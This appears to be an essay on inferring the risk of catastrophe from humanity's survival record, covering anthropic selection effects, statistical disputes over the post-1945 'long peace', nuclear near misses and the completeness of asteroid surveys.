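Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect could not distort. For most of the catastrophes they consider, they found it in other objects in space. For example, a tiny black hole might swallow a planet from the inside. This could have happened to Mars or Neptune without affecting life on Earth, but every planet from Mercury to Neptune is still there after 4.6 billion years.

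Vacuum decay is the exception. In this speculative scenario, empty space drops into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Nobody could see it destroy another planet and survive, because the destruction would reach the observer at the same moment as the light from that planet.

For vacuum decay, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang and multiplied it by exp(−t/τ), the chance that a region was still intact, where τ is the average time before a region decays. They did not need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that delay reduces the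 chance of remaining intact by the same factor for early and late planets.

If the mean time between sterilising catastrophes, τ, were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth did. The figure falls to 1% if τ is 1.6 billion years, and to 0.1% if it is 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore claim 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes sterilise a habitable planet no more than about once in a billion years.

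The physicist Adrian Kent replied that you generally can't infer the rate from the formation date, because most catastrophes can only destroy a planet that already exists (Kent 2005, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*). Suppose one planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and another after 9 billion, and observers take 4.5 billion years to evolve on either. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, both planets have the same chance of lasting that long. A higher rate makes observers rarer on both planets but doesn't change the share who live on the later one.

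The factor exp(−t/τ) is correct only if the catastrophe would also have prevented the planet from forming and could have done so at the same rate ever since the Big Bang. Kent thinks this is implausible for most of the catastrophes under discussion. For instance, a black hole that arrived before the solar system existed would probably not have stayed nearby until it formed.

Vacuum decay does meet the condition, because no planet can form in space that has already decayed. If τ were a billion years, the region around the later planet would be about 55 times less likely than the region around the earlier one to stay intact until observers evolved. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version of their paper. The extended version uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, and this narrower argument survives his objection.

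The result also covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it is much narrower than a bound on human extinction. An impact that killed every human but spared bacteria would not count.

### How long observers take to appear

To address the selection objection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to measure how far selection could distort their bound. They suppose that early humans had to reach a further stage, such as language or science, before anyone could study the species' past. They call this stage observerhood. They then recalculate the probability of surviving 200,000 years at each extinction rate, given that humanity lasted long enough to reach observerhood.

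In their simplest model, observerhood has the same chance of arriving every year. The bias is greatest when that yearly chance is close to zero, and even then the likelihood of an extinction rate μ changes only from exp(−μt) to

(1 + μt) exp(−μt)

The bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The bias stays within a factor of two because, when the extinction rate is high, species far more often reach observerhood by developing it unusually early than by surviving for an unusually long time. Suppose a species like ours typically dies out after 1,000 years, while observerhood takes a million years on average. The few species that reach it will typically have done so after about 1,000 years, so their observers will look back on a short history. Ours is 200 times longer, which is still strong evidence against such a high extinction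 rate.

The bias grows if the arrival of observerhood is more predictable. In one further model, the chance of reaching it rises over time. In another, humanity has to pass through several steps in sequence. Having many steps makes early arrival very unlikely, because every step would have to happen quickly. But our history is unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 only in an extreme version with about 16 steps, where observerhood has less than a one in a trillion chance of arriving within 10,000 years.

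In the extreme case, observers cannot arise until a fixed time w has passed. The likelihood is then exp(−μ(t − w)), so only the years after w count as evidence. If w is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count, and the bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. If w is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood equals 1 at every extinction rate. All observers would then look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous their world, so on this analysis that history would provide no evidence about the extinction rate.

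Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that science could arise only after a fixed wait. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about a two in a billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. Someone who thinks we survived through that much luck should also accept that, with some luck, science could have arisen sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

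The African finds make a rigid timetable less likely, but they are weaker evidence that a species could be dating its own fossils within 10,000 years of its origin, which the argument needs if the extinction rate is that high.

### Why the shadow may not matter

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is needed. Thomas starts from the principle that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have. That evidence isn't weaker just because we could not easily have had different evidence.

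Thomas's main example is called *Supervolcano*. There is one Earthling in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack is the nth Earthling, for some large n. He knows Q but not P, and he finds from the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations. None of them ended life, since Jack is alive. Thomas argues that Jack should conclude that P is close to f.

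Much of the appeal of the worry about selection comes from an analogy with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so when she catches only fish longer than six inches, she learns nothing about smaller ones. Similarly, it seems that Jack can't find a fatal eruption in his past.

Thomas replies that Sarah also has the net itself as evidence. Suppose she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Its large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Jack's counterpart to the net is the fact that he is the nth Earthling. Once he takes that fact into account, the absence of fatal eruptions gives him no further evidence. But an nth Earthling is much more likely to exist if fatal eruptions are rare.

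Survivorship bias is similar. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because he selected people who had already lived to 100. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence.

These analogies show only that the answer could go either way. To settle it, Thomas moves from an ordinary coin to the supervolcano in small steps:

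- Jacob flips a coin many times and gets heads with frequency f. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to f.
- Jacob's dog may bark each time she sees heads, but she stays silent throughout. If there were h heads and she stays quiet after each with probability q, the chance of complete silence is q^h, whatever the coin's bias. Once Jacob knows the number of heads, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin.
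- Eruptions replace heads, and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill, a Martian who is in no danger, studies the Earth's record and finds eruptions with frequency f, none of them fatal. She should reason as Jacob did.
- Jack has the same information about the Earth as Jill. He knows that he is Jack and she knows that she is Jill, but neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another. He should therefore reach her conclusion.

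The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is right, but it starts from a known chance of eruption and works out the frequency survivors should expect to see. Jack needs to infer the chance from the frequency. Suppose there was one eruption in 11 periods, it was not fatal, and Q is 0.1. We can then compare the hypotheses that the true chance of an eruption is 1/11 and that it is 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
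|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

If Jack takes his survival for granted, the single eruption points towards the higher chance, as Ćirković and colleagues warn. But survival is 281 times as probable if the chance is 1/11 as it is under the higher chance. Combining the two gives a ratio of 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11, exactly what Jacob would get from one head in 11 flips. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also found that the evidence from survival exactly cancels the effect of taking survival for granted.

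Thomas's argument leaves ordinary statistical uncertainty in place. If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find none in his past and should think that P is close to zero, though the true value will probably be somewhat higher. But the same is true of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, even when nobody's existence depends on the result.

Thomas finds a similar omission in the observer models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humanity lasted long enough to reach observerhood, and ask what the 200,000 years add. But lasting that long is already evidence of a low extinction rate. Once he includes it, the likelihood is

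exp(−μt) × (the chance that observers appear within time t, if humanity survives)

The chance in brackets is the same at every extinction rate, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rates. The original bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 therefore hold even if observers always take 200,000 years to emerge.

The same reasoning simplifies the case of vacuum decay. Thomas directly uses the 13.7 billion years that our region of space has lasted to estimate, at 95% confidence, that the average time before decay is at least 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom derived a lower bound of 2.5 billion years from the formation date.

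The cancellation requires that the appearance of observers not depend on the hazard rate, which is doubtful for some hazards. Ćirković argues that humans would not exist today without an asteroid impact of roughly the right size 65 million years ago. If large impacts help observers to evolve, our existence is some evidence that impacts are common. But once we know how many impacts there were and when, we learn nothing more about their rate from the fact that one of them helped us to evolve.

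### Counting the observers

Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, whereas the result of Jacob's coin flips presumably does not affect it. Thomas makes a more disputed assumption that this difference does not matter, so anyone who knows the chance of an event should normally have that degree of confidence that it happens.

One objection starts with a fair coin that determines how many people will ever exist, 10 if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Jacob is one of them either way. Suppose he has forgotten who he is and gives heads a probability of 1/2. Learning that he is Jacob raises this to 10/11, because a random person is ten times as likely to be Jacob in the smaller world. He therefore cannot assign 1/2 both before and after he remembers his name.

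Thomas thinks the probability of 1/2 applies afterwards, when Jacob is in the normal position of someone flipping a coin. This is surely the more natural choice, because otherwise ordinary judgements about chance would depend on how many people the result eventually affects. But the doomsday argument depends on the opposite reasoning, and it still has defenders.

Readers discussing Rose (2024), a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, tested how much this choice matters. One of them, Trammell, imagined a world that lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two values are equally likely at the start. What should the observer in the second year believe about that risk?

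Two standard rules apply to such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they give extra weight to worlds with more observers. Both rules give the higher risk a probability of 36%, the same as Bayes' rule gives for someone watching from outside. If survival provided no evidence, the probability would still be 50%.

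Lukas Finnveden noticed that the agreement no longer holds if there is a second planet with the same unknown risk. The self-sampling assumption then gives the higher risk a probability of 38.5%, rising to about 41% with a very large number of planets. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, which gives extra weight to the higher risk even in the first year, before anyone has survived anything. Finnveden found this convincing. He added that a real anthropic shadow would probably appear if people compared themselves only with others living at the same stage of a civilisation's history, but neither of them found a defence of that rule in the 2010 paper.

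So Thomas seems to be right on the main point, and people who reject his view of chance still have to count survival as evidence under either standard rule.

Will Howard raised a more practical objection in the same discussion. In his example, each player draws balls from a jar with replacement and loses at the first red ball. After many rounds, the remaining players must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of losing. Having seen only green balls, they all conclude that red is rare and choose to draw, including any whose jar is 20% red. This looks like a mistake that one could have predicted before the game began.

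Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Suppose 1,000 players have jars that are 1% red and another 1,000 have jars that are 20% red. After 20 rounds, about 818 players with the safer jars remain, and about 12 with the dangerous ones. Drawing again is the wrong choice for those 12, and they can't know that. But if all the survivors ignored their record, the other 818 would make the wrong choice.

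## Wars and near misses since 1945

Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about the danger from war, because the weapons that might turn a war into an existential catastrophe are only 81 years old. The absence of nuclear attacks over that time puts an upper bound of 3.7% on the annual probability of one, which is not reassuring. Researchers have drawn further evidence from the period by comparing its wars with earlier ones and by studying the occasions when nuclear war nearly began.

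The comparison with earlier wars has led to the best-studied dispute about how long an absence must last before it counts as evidence. No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the world wars, and scholars call this period the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that it is part of a broad decline in violence, but his critics think it may be luck.

Large wars are only a proxy for existential catastrophes. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths, less than 1% of the world's population, and civilisation recovered. Even proof that such wars had ended would not rule out an accidental nuclear war. Still, if two centuries of data are not enough to settle whether huge wars have become rarer, a shorter record of even rarer events will be less conclusive.

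### A peace that could be luck

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the long peace could have occurred by chance even if the risk of war never changed. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The model goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied the statistics of war in the mid-20th century. It is stationary, meaning that new wars start at a constant average rate, here one every 1.91 years, and their sizes always come from the same distribution. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, that distribution is a power law, in which the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at 1.53, which makes wars that pass a million deaths only about 3.4 times rarer than wars that pass 100,000. A process like this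 can easily produce decades of fairly small wars and then an enormous one.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counts a war as large if it is in the deadliest quarter of a list of 95 wars, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset repeatedly simulated this history, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the whole list. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the long peace. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939, when ten large wars began.

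The 62% is so high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the simulated history. For a 64-year period chosen in advance, the chance of five or fewer large wars is only about 11%, assuming that wars begin at the average rate (about 34 in that time) and that each has a one in four chance of being large. Someone who noticed the quiet first and then looked for an explanation should use the 62%, while someone who had predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would prevent large wars could use the 11%, though even that is weak evidence of a change.

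Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that large wars would continue at the slower post-war rate. That rate would have to last another 100 to 140 years before 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the real one. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a war well above the threshold.

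The risk may still have changed since 1945. Clauset concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic, and that efforts to prevent war have not yet altered the statistics enough for anyone to tell whether they are working. In an interview with Nautilus, he added that a model with information about who fights, where and why might make it possible to tell sooner.

If the risk has stayed the same, it is high. The stationary model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years. It also gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, although Clauset warns against treating this as a prediction. He takes the lack of such a war in earlier history as a sign that the rules of conflict must have changed at some point. But the world had fewer than a billion people in 1800, so a war of that size was impossible for most of history.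 Data from two centuries of wars cannot establish whether the power law holds for wars that kill nearly everyone, which are the ones that matter for extinction.

### Looking for the date of a change

Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, and his colleague Céline Cunen analysed the same data in 2018. They searched for the date that best divided the 51 wars above the power-law threshold into two groups with different exponents, rather than testing 1945 as the dividing date. The best date was 7 February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 1.93 for the 14 later ones.

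With the earlier exponent, a war that passes the threshold has about a 3% chance of growing to the size of the Second World War, compared with about 0.07% with the later one. Given how often wars above the threshold began in each period, the chance of a war that large within a century falls from about 54% to under 3%.

Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007, meaning that so large a difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats 1965 as if the researchers had fixed it beforehand, when they had picked it because the contrast there was greatest. Of two tests that do not assume a date, one did not detect a change and the other had a p-value of 0.06. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018) quotes Cunen herself as saying that the 1965 date was not "bomb-proof".

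The most likely date of a change moved to 1950 when Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all 95 wars instead of the largest 51. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess, but that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues ran a more flexible search in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (*Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, 2020), allowing any number of changes and including civil wars and other conflicts as well as wars between states. They first tested their methods on artificial data. When the data contained no change, one of their two criteria still produced at least one false detection in nearly half the trials, and the other did much worse. They therefore put most trust in dates that both criteria identified.

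In the Correlates of War data, the criteria all identified changes in 1913 and 1946. Other versions of the data suggested further changes in the 1830s and 1990s. The changes in 1913 and 1946 mark the beginning and end of an exceptionally violent period, so they support a long peace in a limited sense. The world after 1946 was less deadly than during the two world wars, but not necessarily safer than in the 19th century, which also had long periods without a huge war.

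Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, reanalysed these data and again found breaks at 1913 and 1946. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because their method makes it harder to place a break far from dates the analyst considers plausible, and they had chosen 1914 and 1939. The method removed several other breaks that a standard search had found. They also used the same wars as Fagan and colleagues, so the agreement adds almost no new evidence about the world.

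*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) reports that the gaps between interstate conflicts since 1816 also follow a power law. Very long gaps are therefore more common than they would be if conflicts began at a constant rate. If the same holds for large wars, a long peace is even weaker evidence that anything has changed.

### Why the same wars give different answers

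Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, measured each war by battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, included civil wars, and tried 1950 as well as 1945 as the dividing date. Each choice strengthened the evidence against "no change", and they rejected that hypothesis when they combined all three. For absolute deaths in wars between states, however, they found practically identical exponents before and after 1945 (1.54 and 1.55). They say their results do not refute Clauset's, because the share of humanity killed in wars can fall while the number of deaths stays as unpredictable as before.

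Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown more than eightfold since 1800, so this measure will nearly always show a decline. Defenders of the per-person measure reply that it tracks what most people care about, the chance that a war will kill them. Extinction also depends on the share of humanity killed. But a falling share is reassuring only if the deadliest possible war has not grown along with the population, which is hard to believe given nuclear weapons.

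The choice of date matters because there are so few large wars. Moving the boundary by 20 years shifts only a handful of them from one period to the other, but that is enough to change the result. Hjort's exponents differ sharply before and after 1965, while Spagat and van Weezel's hardly differ before and after 1945.

A deeper disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo analyse violent conflicts over the past 2,000 years. They find no memory in the times between the largest conflicts, so a long gap does not make the next one more or less likely. They conclude that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling, and that yearly averages lead people to underestimate it. Elsewhere they write that "there is no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk".

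Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that nobody can conclude this without comparing the periods before and after the supposed change. Spagat and van Weezel give the example of a coin that has a 50% chance of heads for 500 flips and a 30% chance for the next 65. It would land heads about 270 times in 565 flips, close enough to half that nobody would suspect a change. But the last 65 flips would include about 20 heads, a result a fair coin would produce only about one time in a thousand. Similarly, a model can fit 2,000 years of wars well even if the last 70 were different. Spagat and van Weezel also complain that Cirillo and Taleb have not let other researchers examine their data.

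This criticism seems right, and it also applies in part to Clauset's result. Failing to reject "no change" does not make it more probable than the alternatives. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data are equally compatible with the hypothesis that wars with more than five million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945.

In the list of wars that Spagat and van Weezel prefer, 362 began between 1816 and 1945, and two of them, the world wars, were huge. Another 212 began between 1946 and 2007, and none was huge. If each new war still had a 2 in 362 chance of becoming huge, the probability of none in 212 would be 31%. The postwar record is therefore about 3.2 times as probable if huge wars have become impossible as it is if nothing has changed. It is also 2.9 times as probable if they have only become ten times rarer, so it can't show whether huge wars are now impossible or just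 much rarer.

At even prior odds, a ratio of 3.2 gives a 76% probability that something has changed. Another 212 wars without a huge one would raise it to about 91%. Confidence therefore builds gradually, with no jump when a test passes the 95% level after a century. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* cites a Bayesian analysis by van Weezel that gives a probability of at least 66% that the risk of dying in battle has fallen. That is a reasonable summary of how much these data can support, but it is far below the confidence anyone would want before ruling out an existential catastrophe.

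### When many misses mean that none was very near

Counts of battle deaths do not account for near misses, which are events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

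The more near misses there have been, the harder it is to believe that each was very dangerous. This weakens the conclusion people often draw from these stories, that only luck has prevented nuclear war. Suppose there have been 20 near misses, all with the same chance of ending in war. The probability of surviving all of them was about one in a million if that chance was 50%, and 36% if it was 5%. The record is therefore about 375,000 times as probable at 5% as at 50%, which is enough to overturn almost any prior belief in the higher figure.

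The same record does little to distinguish a 5% chance of war per near miss from a lower one. Surviving 20 near misses is only 2.3 times as probable at a 1% chance each as at 5%. A 5% chance would still be alarming, because 20 such near misses in 81 years amount to a hazard rate of about 1.2% a year, or about a 71% chance of nuclear war within a century.

Counting near misses doesn't lower the upper bound on the yearly chance of catastrophe. By the rule of three, surviving N near misses bounds the chance that each is fatal at roughly 3/N. If they occurred over T years, the yearly rate of near misses is N/T. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3/T, the same bound we get by counting years and ignoring near misses.

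The count does affect a forecast. One can apply Laplace's rule twice, once to the chance that a year contains a near miss and once to the chance that a near miss turns into war. After 81 years with no war, the risk for the next year is

(N + 1)/83 × 1/(N + 2)

where N is the number of years with a near miss. With no such years, this is 0.6%. With 20, it is 1.15%. So near misses are bad news compared with an equally long record that has none, even though each one survived makes the next look less likely to be fatal. However many there are, the estimate stays below 1/83, or 1.2%, which is what Laplace's rule gives to someone who has never heard of them.

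All this assumes that the near misses were equally dangerous, and they surely were not. Suppose 19 were false alarms with a 0.1% chance of war each, and one was a crisis with a 50% chance. The probability of surviving all 20 is then 49%, higher than the 36% for 20 near misses at 5% each. The factor of 375,000 is evidence against the claim that every near miss had a 50% chance of war, but not against the claim that one of them did. President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis went as high as 50%.

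The list of near misses is incomplete because governments keep many of them secret. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. The story became widely known only about 40 years later.

### Looking inside the near misses

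If the number of near misses adds so little, their value must come from their details. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions because crashes are too rare to reveal every weakness, and a near-collision shows which safeguards failed and which one worked. Analysts can similarly use a fault tree and incidents that ended safely to estimate how often the more common failures that can lead to war occur.

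Take a simple model of war by false alarm, with invented figures. A serious false alarm occurs once every four years. In one case out of ten, the technical checks do not expose it in time. A leader who then believes that an attack is under way orders a launch with probability c. The hazard rate is

0.25 × 0.1 × c = 0.025c

If c is 1%, the rate is 0.025% a year, and if c is 50%, it is 1.25% a year, 50 times higher. Over 81 years, this model would produce 20 serious alarms, of which only about two would get past the checks. The probability of surviving those two is 98% if c is 1% and 25% if c is 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Near misses can therefore give good estimates for the early steps, but the estimate for the last step, which nobody has ever seen completed, remains mostly a matter of judgement.

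The safeguards may also fail together. In a calm year, a leader would probably suspect a computer error, but in a crisis an attack might seem plausible. Suppose c is 1% in normal times and 50% in a crisis, and the world is in crisis 2% of the time. Half the total risk then comes from that 2%. Yet over 81 years we should expect only 0.04 alarms that got past the checks during a crisis, so the record would almost certainly contain none. We would learn very little about such alarms from a long list of false alarms that officers calmly dismissed. Petrov's alarm is valuable evidence partly because it came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

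Those who find near misses reassuring can reply that the safeguards worked. Petrov was not the only person between the alarm and a launch, and leaders have strong reasons to doubt a warning that would oblige them to start a nuclear war. A fault tree can include both facts, but it can't show how reliable the remaining people would have been, because the incident ended before they had to respond to the alarm.

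Governments also change their systems after near misses. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link between their capitals, and engineers corrected the faults behind later false alarms. An estimate based on Cold War incidents therefore describes warning systems and procedures that governments have since replaced. Applying it to the present ones requires a separate judgement about whether they are safer.

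## Searching for a hazard and not finding it

Counting event-free years is a slow way to learn about a rare hazard. For some hazards, people can look for the cause instead. Astronomers can find an asteroid and calculate where it will be in 50 years, so they don't have to wait to see whether it hits.

Let p be the prior probability that the hazard exists and s the detection probability of the search. A search can come up empty because the hazard exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or because there is no hazard, which has probability 1 − p. After an empty search, the probability that the hazard exists is therefore

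p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

Suppose the prior probability that a hazard exists, p, is 10%, and the probability that a search would find it if it exists, s, is 95%. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the hazard exists falls to about 0.55%. The likelihood ratio is 1 − s, or 0.05. For a hazard that strikes at a rate of 1% a year, it would take about 300 event-free years to get evidence that strong.

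The result depends heavily on s. With the same prior, finding nothing leaves a 5.3% probability that the hazard exists if the search would detect it half the time, and 0.11% if the search would detect it 99% of the time.

Repeating the search helps only if the second attempt could find what the first one missed. If two independent searches, each with a 95% chance of detecting the hazard if it exists, both found nothing, they would reduce a 10% prior probability of the hazard to about 0.03%. But if there is a one in ten chance that the method cannot detect this kind of hazard at all, the probability is still 1.6% after one search finds nothing, and no number of repeats can bring it below 1.1%.

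### Following an asteroid forward

Kilometre-sized asteroids are the best example of a hazard whose absence people have established for a stated period. An impact would have global effects. According to Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023), in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years*, none of the known ones threatens the Earth in the next 100 years. (NEOs are near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to ours.)

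That conclusion comes from calculating each orbit forward. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position on several nights and work out which orbits fit the measurements. Because the measurements are imperfect, many slightly different orbits fit. A computer follows a sample of these orbits into the future, allowing for the gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon and the largest asteroids. If astronomers have measured the Yarkovsky effect on the asteroid, a faint push from the heat it gives off, the calculation includes that too. The impact probability is roughly the share of the possible orbits that end in a collision, weighted by how well each fits the measurements.

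Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path well for a century or two. Beyond that, a tiny error in the estimate of how long it takes to go round the Sun adds up with every lap, until the asteroid could be anywhere on its orbit. Passing close to a planet makes the problem much worse, because slightly different approaches lead to very different paths.

Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues extended the forecast to 1,000 years by tracking the distance between the asteroid's orbit and the Earth's, which stays predictable for longer than the asteroid's position along its orbit. A collision can happen only if the orbits come close enough and both bodies reach the crossing at the same time. If the orbits stay well apart, the asteroid can't hit the Earth, wherever it is on its orbit.

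Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues calculated the shortest distance between the orbits of kilometre-sized asteroids and the Earth's orbit over the next millennium, using 21 possible starting orbits for each asteroid. At present, 40 of these asteroids have orbits that come within 1.5 million kilometres of the Earth's, about four times the distance to the Moon. Almost 150 will do so within the next 1,000 years. The team could rule out an impact over the whole period for most of the known population.

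They could not do so for 28 asteroids, which might pass closer than the Moon at a time when nobody can yet predict their position. The top-listed one, 1994 PC1, has about a 0.015% chance per year of passing that close. The figures for all 28 add up to about one such pass every 2,000 years. Even allowing for its gravity, the Earth would fill less than a thousandth of a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit, so if the passes were spread evenly over that disc, the chance of any impact during the millennium would be below 1 in 2,000.

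A particular encounter can be more dangerous than this average suggests. Another asteroid on the list, 1950 DA, will come close in 2880, and an earlier study put its chance of hitting the Earth at about 1 in 4,000. Astronomers tracked it for only 17 days in 1950 and then lost it for half a century.

The argument from 21 trial orbits depends mainly on distance. Where the orbits stay far apart in every trial, and the trials hardly differ from one another, it would take a large error in the physics to bring them together. If all we knew was that 21 out of 21 had missed, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a hit would be 13%. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues say that they were not trying to detect impacts with very small probabilities.

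### How many asteroids are missing

All of this applies only to known asteroids. For undiscovered ones, the important number is the catalogue's completeness, which is the share of all near-Earth asteroids of a given size that it contains. Completeness serves as the detection probability in the formula above. It is hard to estimate because undiscovered asteroids can't be counted.

One method is to simulate the search. Deienno, Denneau and colleagues (2024), in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes*, simulated a very large number of asteroids and worked out which of them ATLAS, a network of four survey telescopes, would have seen. If the telescopes would have detected half the simulated asteroids of a certain kind, the real population of that kind is about twice the number they detected. Another method uses repeat sightings. If 95 of every 100 asteroids that cross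 a telescope's view are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete.

Deienno and colleagues estimate that 88% of near-Earth asteroids larger than roughly a kilometre have been found. An earlier simulation, based on a different telescope, gave 91%, and the repeat-sightings method gave about 95%. The simulations have few large asteroids to work with, so the 95% figure may be the most accurate.

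NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 known asteroids larger than a kilometre and an estimated 50 still to find, so the catalogue is about 95% complete for that size. For asteroids larger than 140 metres, it lists 11,343 known and about 14,000 still to find, which is about 45% complete. In February, The Washington Times (2026) reported a rounder figure of 40% from NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast.

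Even the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre is uncertain. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates that there are 830, give or take 60, which is fewer than NASA says astronomers have already found. This can happen because astronomers infer most asteroids' sizes from their brightness. A small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one, so the count depends on how reflective astronomers assume asteroids are.

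The formula uses the share of asteroids already found to calculate the chance of an impact. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth once every 6 million years on average, which is a 1 in 60,000 chance per century. If astronomers have found 95% of them and none of those is on course to hit us, the chance falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. The true figure is probably lower, because the biggest asteroids are the easiest to see. By comparison, humanity's long survival shows only that the total risk of extinction from natural hazards is below about 1 in 1,000 per century.

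The search has ruled out much less of the risk from smaller asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) puts the impact rate for objects above 140 metres at about 0.009% a year, or 0.9% a century. Astronomers have found 45% of these objects, and none is a serious threat, so the chance of an impact from the rest is about 0.5% a century. Asteroids near the lower end of that size range would cause regional damage, so the remaining risk is much more to cities than to the survival of humanity.

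These calculations assume that the missing asteroids are no more dangerous than the known ones. Deienno and colleagues found that one major survey telescope, which does not monitor the southern sky, had trouble detecting asteroids on some kinds of orbit. If every survey had the same blind spot, a catalogue could be 95% complete overall yet contain almost none of the asteroids most likely to hit Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that this is unlikely. Newly found asteroids keep turning up on orbits similar to those of known ones, and a hidden population could exist only if the surveys had a bias that nobody has noticed in the history of asteroid discovery.

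*Mission Opportunities for Human Exploration of Nearby Planetary Bodies* (2016) notes that the US National Research Council's estimate of about 940 objects larger than a kilometre excludes long-period comets. These comets spend nearly all of their time too far away to see, and one that reaches us in 2090 may not be visible to any telescope now, so a catalogue can't rule them out for the next century. The forecast for comets still has to come from how often they have hit the Earth in the past.

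### A probability that rose before it fell

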